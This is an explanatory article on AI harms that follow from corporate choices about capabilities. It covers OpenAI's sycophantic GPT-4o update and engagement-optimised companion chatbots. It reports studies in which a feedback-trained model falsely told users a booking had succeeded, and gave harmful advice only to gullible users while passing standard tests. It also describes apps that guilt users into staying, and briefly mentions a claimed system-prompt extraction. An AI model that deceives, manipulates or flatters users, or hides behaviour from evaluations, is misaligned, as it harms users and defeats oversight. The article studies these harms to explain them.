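# Harms caused by deliberate corporate decisions about which AI capabilities to build

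## What it means for a decision, rather than a fault, to cause harm

Companies that build or deploy artificial intelligence (AI) decide what their systems will do, and a system can hurt people even when it works as intended. Starbucks, for example, introduced a scheduling program that predicted how busy each store would be and set employees' shifts to match. Even accurate predictions could harm staff, because shifts changed constantly, often at short notice, and weekly hours varied so much that workers struggled to plan their finances or their lives outside work. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Hoffmann (2025) thinks it unlikely that Starbucks meant to cause hardship. The company wanted to save money and did not account for employees' need for predictable hours in the design.

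Starbucks' scheduler hurt people through a capability decision, which is a company's choice to build, train for, switch on, release or withhold something an AI system can do. This differs from a malfunction, in which the system behaves in a way its maker did not intend, and from misuse, in which a user does harm with the system against its maker's intentions. In 2023, for example, members of the forum 4chan misused a voice-cloning model from the company ElevenLabs to make celebrities appear to say hateful things.

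A harm comes from a decision rather than a fault if it would remain even when the system did exactly what its maker specified. In Arkansas, a program that set hours of home care for disabled people mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and got the calculation wrong for more than 19% of those it covered. Correcting the program would remove that harm. By contrast, the online marketplaces Naver, Coupang and Amazon India have faced accusations of rigging their search and recommendation algorithms to favour their own products. If the accusations are true, competitors lost sales because the algorithms worked as intended.

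Misuse is harder to classify. A voice-cloning model does what its maker specified whenever it clones a voice, no matter who is using it. The question is then whether the maker could foresee the harmful use and had some way to prevent it. The dispute over image editing in Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, centers on this question.

The test also needs care because developers train a modern AI model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They run the model on many examples and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine what it produces, until the results score well. Often the score is a reward signal, which makes the behaviour it rewards more likely. A company that picks a reward therefore also picks behaviour, and may find out only later what that behaviour is. After release, it can run A/B tests, in which some users get a new version and the company compares what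 they do with what everyone else does. It can keep the weights on its own servers or publish them for anyone to run and modify. It can also turn a model that answers questions into an AI agent, a system that takes actions by itself, such as browsing the web or running programs.

*TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale AI risks (Critch and Russell, 2023), describes a fictional case in which it is hard to tell whether a decision or a fault caused the harm. A technology company releases an email helper that drafts replies and privately explains to the user why each reply is a good idea. The helper learns from positive feedback, which it gets whenever the user sends the suggested message. Users send more of the suggestions when the explanations make them nervous about the other person, so the helper gradually learns to encourage secrecy and the fear of giving offence, although nobody designed it to.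 The helper malfunctioned relative to the product's purpose, even though it did what its reward signal specified.

It seems best to count the reward signal as part of the specification, since that is the part the company chose. The harm then comes from a decision, but that doesn't mean the company deserves much blame. The people in the story don't know what they are teaching the helper, and later wish they had asked users how they felt about their email.

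The same argument arises over real cases such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, an essay on Schneier on Security, says developers "choose to train models that please users with flattery". But the essay gives no evidence of what the developers wanted, and flattery can also result unintentionally from a reward based on users' approval, as OpenAI suspected had happened with its GPT-4o update in 2025.

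### Six mechanisms of harm

Hoffmann's report is the most useful attempt to sort actual incidents by how the harm came about. It draws on the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of more than 1,200 reported harms and near misses. From a close study of over 200 incidents Hoffmann derived six mechanisms, the first three intentional and the rest unintentional:

- Harm by design comes from a system built for a harmful purpose. Apps that generate fake nude images of real people belong here, and so do AI weapons, whose use may be lawful.
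- AI misuse is harm that users do against the developer's intentions.
- Attacks on AI systems cause harm when someone compromises a system and changes or stops what it does.
- AI failures are errors, malfunctions and biased outputs.
- Failures of human oversight happen when the person who should catch a system's mistakes doesn't. The testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for cheating in an English test for immigrants to Britain. The software flagged 97% of recordings, and human reviewers still went on to declare more than half of those tests invalid. The British government cancelled visas on the strength of the results.
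- Integration harm is a side effect of putting a working system with no harmful aim into the wrong setting. Starbucks' scheduler is one of Hoffmann's examples. Another is the gunfire detector that Chicago's police adopted, which sent officers out so often that they reached emergency callers more slowly.

Harm by design and integration harm meet the test most directly, but other categories on the list also include harms from capability decisions. US road-safety investigators found many crashes in which a car's driver-assistance system had returned control to the driver less than a second before impact. A driver who fails to react in that time has, in a sense, failed at oversight, but the manufacturer chose a design that depended on that oversight.

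To check the scheme, Hoffmann then applied it to a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failures played a part in 89, far more than any other mechanism. Another 48 could not be assigned to either harm by design or misuse, because outsiders couldn't tell whether someone had built a model for the harmful purpose or abused an ordinary one. (An incident can involve several mechanisms, so the counts do not add up to 200.)

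Hoffmann reads the 89 as evidence that organisations keep deploying AI for jobs it cannot yet do reliably. Deploying it is a decision, so these harms are not just malfunctions. The method also undercounts deliberate harm. Hoffmann regards intention as a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard of easily foreseeable harm somewhere in the middle, but the classification allowed only yes or no. Doubtful cases were classified as unintentional unless there was evidence to the contrary, and that evidence is mostly held inside companies, where researchers cannot get it. So a company that foresaw the harm and quietly went ahead will tend to be counted under integration harm, along with companies that foresaw nothing.

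The database is also distorted because it depends on press reports, which over-represent spectacular events, and because it misses harms that build up slowly, such as the effect of AI companions on human relationships. These data cannot show how large the undercount is.

### Knowing and going ahead

Critch and Russell, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, start from accountability instead. Their taxonomy covers harm on the scale of a whole society, including harm to individuals once it is widespread enough, and it takes the form of a decision tree:

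1. Is one group, such as a company, primarily accountable for the technology? If not, the risk is diffusion of responsibility. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many firms together wiped over a trillion dollars off US shares within minutes.
2. Did the creators expect a major effect on society? If not, the impact is "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect a substantial risk? If not, it is "worse than expected", like the email helper.
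4. Did they intend harm? If not, this is willful indifference: knowingly letting harm happen as a side effect of another goal such as profit.
5. Were they acting for a state? The answer separates criminal weaponization from state weaponization.

Willful indifference has no category of its own in CSET's scheme. Critch and Russell illustrate it with a fictional company, X-corp, whose automated A/B testing tries out new settings to attract more users. The system finds that X-corp grows faster when its users create problems for one another that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain that the company has no adequate way of checking whether users benefit, but the company never finds it convenient to change a profitable strategy. One employee brings in a non-profit auditor, but the testing system is too opaque to analyse and no regulation requires X-corp to make it intelligible.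 The audit finds no conclusive evidence of wrongdoing, and X-corp continues as before.

The mechanism is almost the same as in the email story, except that somebody at X-corp notices. No one there decides to hurt users, only to leave a successful test running and put off looking into it. A story can't show how common this is, but this one shows that such harm requires little malice.

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish harm caused by deliberate corporate decisions from both accidents and misuse, and give examples from older industries. Tobacco companies learned from their own research that cigarettes caused cancer, and kept selling them. Grey and Segerie also include Meta, which they say continued to design addictive features after internal research linked Instagram to harm among teenagers. Meta disputes this account. In their examples, the companies began with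 ordinary intentions and learned of the harm later. If that is typical, the decision to examine is often whether to keep a feature, rather than whether to launch it.

Indifference to harm also costs a company less when the people injured are not its customers. Economists call a cost that falls on people who are not party to a transaction an externality. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), an analysis of 499 publicly reported incidents, found that most of the incidents hurt people who had not interacted with the system.

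### Four degrees of fault

Criminal law distinguishes more carefully between the kinds of fault that lie between accident and malice. The *Model Penal Code*, which many American states have drawn on for their criminal law, defines four degrees of fault. The last column below, which is not part of the Code, gives the kind of record that would point to each degree at an AI company.

| Degree | State of mind about the harm | Evidence that would point to it |
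|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the harm is the person's conscious object | A specification or sales pitch whose point is the harm |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the harm is practically certain | Internal measurements of the harm, dated before the decision to continue |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | A warning that reached the decision-makers, who released the product anyway |
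| Negligence | The person should have been aware of such a risk but wasn't | No warning on file, although published research had described the danger |

For recklessness and negligence, the lapse must also be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved.

Recklessness differs from negligence in that someone actually noticed the risk, which gives companies an incentive not to look. The Code partly remedies this by treating a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists as knowing it, unless the person actually believes otherwise. So a company that strongly suspects many of its users are children could not plead ignorance merely because it had declined to count them. However, this rule does not apply to predictions. The company knows that a product will injure those children, in the Code's sense, only if it is aware that injury is practically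 certain.

Any large carmaker can be practically certain that some people will die in its cars, and a chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users can be similarly certain that rare harms will occur. Judging such a company's decision therefore depends largely on whether the risk was justifiable, given what users gained and what it would have cost to make the product safer, and not only on whether the company knew about the risk.

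AI programs do not have intentions in the way that humans do, as a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2024) points out, so the law has to look to the intentions of the people who design, deploy and use them. The law firm Jones Walker applies the same categories to criminal cases against developers, asking whether the developer intended the wrongdoing, knew that it was likely, or consciously ignored clear risks. If the misuse was unforeseeable, civil claims or regulation may be the only recourse.

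A company's knowledge is usually scattered among its employees. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, explains that in Britain and Canada a company is directly at fault only through people senior enough to count as its "directing minds", though it can also be liable for wrongs by junior staff. Some American courts have accepted "collective scienter", which lets them combine what several employees knew. If X-corp's engineers understood the tests and its support staff heard the complaints, but no executive had put the two together, X-corp might avoid direct fault under the British rule but not in an American court that accepts collective scienter.

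### Too broad, or too hidden?

One objection is that every harm traces back to some decision, because somebody always chose the data, the deadline and the amount of testing. Petrin makes a similar point about the law, arguing that harm can generally be traced to corporate failures in areas such as design, testing or deployment, and that genuine gaps are probably rare.

*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked 202 workers and 197 developers what traits an AI system should have for particular tasks, such as whether it should be practical or imaginative. The researchers then used a language model to judge from news reports whether a workplace incident had happened because a system had the opposite trait to the one workers wanted. They attributed 74% of these mismatches to developers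 because the developers surveyed preferred the trait that caused the harm. But the survey covered developers in general, not the people who built the systems involved, so the figure is better evidence of what developers prefer than of what any company decided.

A design preference alone does not meet the test, because nearly everything would then qualify and the category would be useless. The harm from the Arkansas program also traces back to someone's decision about testing, but fixing the error ends the harm, and a company normally has no reason to want the error. Starbucks' scheduler has no error to fix, and its harm ends when the company agrees to give up some of the savings. A few cases are borderline, such as a company that releases a product it knows to be defective. It makes sense to count those as capability decisions, since the company could foresee the failure.

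The other objection, that outsiders rarely see what a company knew, is harder to answer. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,001 AI incidents and matched 1,901 of them to the reports that companies must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator. In half of the matched cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves. The filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to things like public information and the distribution of power, which often occur without a malfunction. These filings exist to inform investors, so leaving a risk out does not prove that a company was unaware of it or hiding it. The sample also excludes privately held companies, including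 OpenAI, which the paper links to more incidents than any company in the sample except Google's parent, Alphabet.

The test does not require knowing what anyone was thinking, because what a product does and what its maker says it is for are often public. The degree of fault is harder to establish, though courts can sometimes infer it. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior gives the example of an autonomous car that runs a red light, where the circumstances alone may be enough. But that inference works because nobody builds a car to run red lights. When a chatbot keeps a lonely user talking until three in the morning, we can't tell from the conversation whether it is broken or performing as its maker hoped.

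*Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes formal measures of what a company knows and maps them onto legal standards such as actual knowledge and wilful blindness. Outsiders could use these measures only if companies kept the necessary records and handed them over. For now, the evidence comes mainly from lawsuits, leaks and companies' own accounts of their mistakes, so the best-documented decisions are a poor guide to how often such decisions happen.

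## How a company decides what to build and release

Companies rarely make a single decision to build and release an AI capability. Different people decide what to research, what to reward in training, what to turn on by default and when to release it, and each choice limits the later ones. Most of what outsiders know about this process concerns OpenAI, because its staff have talked to reporters and the company published an unusually frank account of a bad decision about an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model. Other companies may divide the work differently.

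### From research budget to withdrawal

Executives decide what to research and how much computing power each project gets, and they judge mainly by revenue, demand and what rivals are doing. DT Next's *High-wire act*, a republished New York Times article from 2026, describes how OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reviewed the company's projects with Fidji Simo and the finance chief, Sarah Friar. They chose to put resources into coding tools that OpenAI could sell to businesses. (Simo has since left, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*.)

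Research without customers can lose out when a company allocates its computing power. OpenAI had promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control AI far more capable than people. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never got that share and received far less, through a budget that the company reassessed every quarter. When OpenAI's image generator went viral in March 2025, the company took computing power from research to keep it running, Gizmodo reported. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described this as "sacrificing the future for the present".

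Contracts for chips and data centres are harder to change than a quarterly budget. OpenAI committed to $1.4 trillion of them in the summer and autumn of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal article reproduced by Low (2025) in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. Having to pay for them makes it harder for the company to turn down anything that brings in users.

Researchers and engineers choose the training objective. For GPT-4o, they relied heavily on comparisons between pairs of responses, which ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day. The engineers turned the users' choices into a reward signal. In the article that Low reproduced, people who worked on the model said early versions trained this way were not much better at science or reasoning. But these versions did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers.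 Engineers kept relying on the signal in later updates, although some colleagues had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

A bad objective is hard to remove from a model because its effects are mixed in the weights with everything else the model learned. The company can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that this affects the model's behavior less than further training does. Otherwise the company has to retrain the model or return to an older version and lose the improvements made since.

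Product managers choose features and defaults, such as which model people get, whether it remembers earlier conversations and how warmly it talks. They base these choices largely on usage. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) that OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT in early 2023, and that this was controversial inside the company. Their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure. A default affects everyone who never opens the settings, and people get used to it, so the company can lose customers if it takes the default away.

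In the launch review, testers and safety staff collect the evidence, and someone more senior usually decides. A bad result on some tests stops the release, while other tests only inform the decision, so whoever sorts the tests into these two groups partly determines the outcome in advance. An approved version also tends to become the baseline for judging the next one, so a fault that gets through one review may come to look normal.

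Executives and policy staff decide who gets access, weighing possible misuse against demand. In 2020 OpenAI's staff argued over Replika, an app that used the company's language model to power AI companions. Some thought this was too risky for emotionally vulnerable people, while others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together. A company can withdraw a model fairly easily while the model runs on its own servers and only consumers use it, but withdrawal is slower once other businesses have built software on the model. On its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI promises these businesses at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires it to withdraw a model sooner. A company cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them.

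After release, the company's investigators mostly find the problems they look for. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini, a smaller model, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. But that spring, Hill and Valentino-DeVries found, its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. When a fault goes unnoticed for longer, more people come to depend on the version that has it.

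### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the update, gives a fuller account of a launch going wrong than any of the other sources. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The weight given to each signal shapes the resulting model.

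The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT responses. It also brought in fresher data and changed how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This can happen without anyone asking for flattery. Suppose an honest response scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal carries 80% of the weight, the honest response scores higher overall, 7.4 to 6.6. If the two signals count equally, the flattering one scores higher, 7.5 to 6.5, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

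The finished update then went through the launch review. The offline tests, which put fixed sets of questions to the model, generally looked good, as did the A/B tests on a small number of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that engineers had made many candidate versions and that one, known internally as HH, stood out in these tests. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

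OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to each new model at length, which it called a "vibe check". Some of them said this model felt slightly off. No test in the review measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged it and a rival, Anthropic, had built such a test in 2022. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users.

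The company had to choose between good metrics and a few people's unease. It launched the model because the users who tried it had liked it, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The release notes described "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one of them asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI listed more serious effects, including validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt to soften the behaviour, and on Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

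The system prompt may also have contributed to the flattery. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the update's prompt, which told the model to adapt to the user's tone and "match the user's vibe". If the claim is right, some of the flattery came from an instruction that somebody at OpenAI wrote. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and listed refining both training and system prompts among the remedies.

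OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B tests look good
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- improve its offline and A/B tests and add one for sycophancy
- check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec
- let volunteers try some updates before release
- announce even small updates, with their known limitations.

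### An accident in training, a choice at launch

OpenAI is responsible for choosing the reward signal that led to the flattery, but nothing in either account suggests that it wanted this result. Its written rules discouraged flattery, and its engineers had reason to think that ratings would help, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

OpenAI launched the model deliberately. By then it had finished the model, seen favourable numbers and received a warning from the people it employed to notice problems the numbers didn't show. A critic quoted by Fortune found it concerning that OpenAI had "trained and deployed" a model whose goals differed so clearly from the company's own. Training and deployment were separate steps, and OpenAI controlled deployment even if training had gone wrong by accident.

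How much blame the launch deserves depends on what the warning said, and accounts of that differ. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. Under the *Model Penal Code*, the launch would suggest recklessness if the decision-makers had received an explicit warning, and negligence if there was only a vague sense that something was off. Neither account names the person who made the final decision.

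It also matters which harm people foresaw. No one is on record as predicting before the launch that this update would feed delusions. But in March Altman had received several puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had, and he had asked colleagues to look into it. Some harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen", according to Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI during the Replika dispute.

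OpenAI's choice of which version to restore is harder to defend than the launch. The company told users that they were back on an earlier version with "more balanced" behaviour, but that version, known internally as GG, dated from late March and was sycophantic too. Altman posted that the last couple of updates had made the model "too sycophant-y". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding. The company did adjust GG's system prompt. But OpenAI had only a vague warning before the April launch, and by the time of the rollback it knew about the problem and still kept a milder form of it as the default for hundreds of millions of people.

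HH, the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI apologised for, was live for only a few days, so it cannot explain most of the harm people associate with GPT-4o. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The extent to which ChatGPT caused these crises is disputed, and OpenAI says it is unclear whether these people would have become ill anyway. If ChatGPT did contribute, the versions before and after HH probably did more harm than HH did.

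### What became of the model and the promises

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users found the new model cold, and some felt they had lost a friend, so CEO Sam Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. The company retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). On a service with 800 million weekly users, that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some of them tried to build their own versions.

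Outside developers kept access for longer. On 17 February 2026, OpenAI shut off the version that was updated to match the one in ChatGPT, but it gave users of the original May 2024 release of GPT-4o until 23 October 2026.

OpenAI has kept its promise of better tests more fully than its other promises. It scored GPT-5's responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones, according to the OpenAI system card. These are large improvements, but a model trained against a particular scorer may learn to get good scores without becoming equally honest elsewhere.

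In October 2025, OpenAI added test sets for emotional reliance and mental health. It still ran mental health tests on an August 2026 update to ChatGPT, and for the first time included tests specifically for users under 18. By September 2026, when OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a new model had to pass alignment tests before the company's own staff could use it widely. OpenAI introduced these tests mainly because GPT-6 Astra was so good at hacking.

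Communication with users has been less consistent. The release notes included a reason for withdrawing the o4-mini version, and those for a voice update in June 2025 listed known limitations. But several notes on changes to ChatGPT's style and personality between January and May 2026 describe only improvements. Users learned of ChatGPT's habit of using teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…" from one of these notes, which announced a reduction in them in March.

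Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI would now stop a launch because of a bad result for personality. In December 2025, executives overruled employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2 to improve it, according to the article in Low. The article doesn't say that the employees' concerns were about safety. Pressure to increase usage remained. In October, Turley told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, Altman called for "better use of user signals", the same kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI says it has changed its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balances feedback against expert review and extensive testing.

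### Why measured benefits win

Launch reviewers can weigh only the evidence they have. In April 2025 the company had metrics showing the benefits of HH, but the evidence of harm was the impression of a few staff members. It had no test for sycophancy, which in practice had the same effect as passing one. Measurement made a difference six weeks later, when monitoring tools recorded a rise in flagged content and the company withdrew the o4-mini version within days.

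The favourable evidence was also weaker than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn users' approval and then ran A/B tests that measured users' approval, including thumbs-up ratings. A flattering model would do well on both. LM Arena has the same weakness, because people there vote for the answer they prefer.

Rare harms are hard to detect even for a company that looks for them. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose an A/B test gives a new version to 10,000 people and compares them with 10,000 others. At that rate, about seven people in each group would show such signs. If the new version doubled the number to 14, the difference could easily be chance. The same test would clearly detect a rise from 50% to 52% in the share of people who return the next day. With hundreds of millions of users, the undetected doubling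 would affect hundreds of thousands of people. Many harms also take months of use to develop, so a short trial would miss them.

Companies can reasonably reply that staff hunches are often wrong, and that a firm that let any tester's discomfort stop a release would deliver few improvements. OpenAI's spokesperson defended counting returning users on the grounds that people return to products they find useful, which is usually true. But a joint study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found the worst mental and social outcomes, on average, among the people who used ChatGPT most. The study doesn't prove that heavy use caused the problems, but it does mean that a company can't tell from return rates whether a user is satisfied or in trouble.

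Measuring harm better would not be enough to prevent it if the company doesn't bear the cost. Suppose a feature earns its maker $10 million, gives users $5 million of benefit and costs other people $40 million, for a net loss to society of $25 million. The $40 million is an externality, which the firm pays for only if forced to, for instance by a lawsuit. If the firm thinks there is a 10% chance of having to cover the whole amount, its expected bill is $4 million, so it still expects to gain $6 million and releases the feature. It would hold the feature back only if it put the chance above 25%, because the expected bill would then exceed the $10 million it earns.

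Now suppose the firm has measured only a quarter of the harm and believes the total is $10 million. Even if it were certain to be held responsible, it would not expect to pay more than it earns, so a firm that cares only about its own profit has no reason to stop. Not measuring harm may also make the firm less likely to pay, because victims will find it harder to prove a harm that nobody recorded.

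Making the firm pay for all the harm can also lead it to drop a feature that benefits society overall. If the same feature did $12 million of harm, society would gain a net $3 million from it. But a firm certain to pay for all the harm would lose $2 million and drop the feature, unless it could charge users for some of the $5 million they gain.

GPT-4o fits the example only in part. The people most at risk were users, who were parties to the transaction, while the harm to their families was an externality in the strict sense. But users could hardly account for a risk that OpenAI itself wasn't measuring and that the usage figures would not have shown.

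## Chatbots designed to hold attention

OpenAI's GPT-4o update flattered people partly because the company had begun rewarding the model for thumbs-up ratings. A chatbot company can also reward long conversations or frequent visits. In each case, the company records what users do, trains a model to get more of that behaviour (or keeps whichever version gets the most), and releases the result. This process can favour flattery, as it did in that update, or pressure to stay, even if nobody asked for either.

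### From a reward to a behaviour

Chai Research, which runs an app where people talk to AI friends, mentors and fictional characters, has been unusually open about this process. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, explain that paying people to judge which replies were engaging would have been slow and expensive, so they inferred this from users' behaviour. In the simplest version, a reply counted as good if the user sent another message and bad if the conversation ended. They trained a small second model to predict this label, using up to 24 million replies. The chatbot then drafted several answers to each message, the second model scored them, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one.

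In live A/B tests, adding the scoring model made conversations up to 70% longer. Chai also followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days and found that retention rose by more than 30%. Because Chai assigned users to the two versions at random, this is good evidence that rewarding continued conversation causes people to talk more and come back more. Conversation length and retention can't show whether users were better off. Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who keep talking find the chatbot captivating.

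That assumption is weakest when a user is trying to leave. If the user says goodbye and the chatbot answers "take care", the conversation ends and the reply is labeled bad. If the chatbot instead says it has one more thing to tell them, the user will probably ask what it is, and the reply is labeled good whether the user stayed out of interest or guilt.

Training on explicit ratings can go wrong in a similar way. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Meta model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The model initially behaved well in nearly all the situations they tested. After a few rounds of training, it encouraged drug use and violence in simulated users who wanted encouragement. It also told users that their trip was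 booked when the booking tool had failed, because admitting the error got bad ratings.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users in a therapy-like setting gullible, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to recognise the gullible users from cues in their background and gave harmful advice only to them. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were the same as before training. The obvious remedies were unreliable. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful advice. Filtering out bad conversations stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it then learned to talk customers out of travelling.

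Within the simulation, the ratings clearly caused the manipulation. But Williams and colleagues simulated all the users and wrote the gullible ones to reward harmful answers. Commercial developers such as OpenAI also combine ratings with other signals. So we can't infer from the experiment how often products behave like this. It is more useful as a warning that launch reviews can miss such behavior, because a model that treats 98% of people well will look fine on average.

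### Pressure at the goodbye

Some companion apps respond to goodbyes much as Chai's label would favour. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports a test of six popular apps. Researchers sent each app 200 farewells, each after only four exchanges of ordinary chat. Two of the researchers then judged whether each reply used emotional tactics to keep the user, such as guilt or a hint of something left unsaid. They found such tactics in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. They found none in replies from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation.

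The audit shows how the apps behaved but not why. These companies earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so they profit when people stay. Yet Chai, the only one with a published method for rewarding longer conversations, had the lowest rate of the five. A chatbot may also plead with users simply because it is imitating clingy characters in fiction, and Chai had trained its model on novels. The percentages do not establish that anyone at PolyBuzz or Talkie ordered guilt trips, though both companies have had public notice of the behaviour since August 2025.

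To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The companion answered with one of six randomly chosen replies, and people could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated, from 0 to 100, how inclined they would be to quit the app. The table gives averages.

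| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Inclination to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

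All five tactics made people stay longer, and random assignment means the effect can be attributed to the tactics. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and many were just being polite. Among a sample of those who wrote back, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

An extra minute or so is hardly harmful, and these were paid participants rather than attached users. The last column is more worrying because the most effective tactic made people no more inclined to quit than a neutral farewell did. Pleading and grabbing put people off, so a company has a commercial reason to remove them, but an A/B test would probably favour the most effective tactic even if the company also tracked how many users left.

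General assistants show milder versions of the same behavior. One participant in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for mental health support, complained that every chat ends with a series of questions and compared this to social media. This is one person's impression, and follow-up questions are often useful.

### Flattery that passes for good advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how flattery affects people who ask for advice about other people. The researchers first compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often. They also collected posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing cases in which the community had decided that they had. The models sided with the poster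 in 51% of these cases.

Three experiments with 2,405 people followed. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Afterwards, those who got the flattering version rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those who got the other version, and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The other two experiments used invented conflicts and found larger effects. Neither the warmth of the chatbot's tone nor telling people that a human had written the reply made a significant difference to their judgements. So making a chatbot less gushing would probably not help much if it still takes the user's side.

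In Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), an earlier version of the paper, participants rated the flattering version's answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Users in OpenAI's A/B tests had also preferred the flattering version of GPT-4o.

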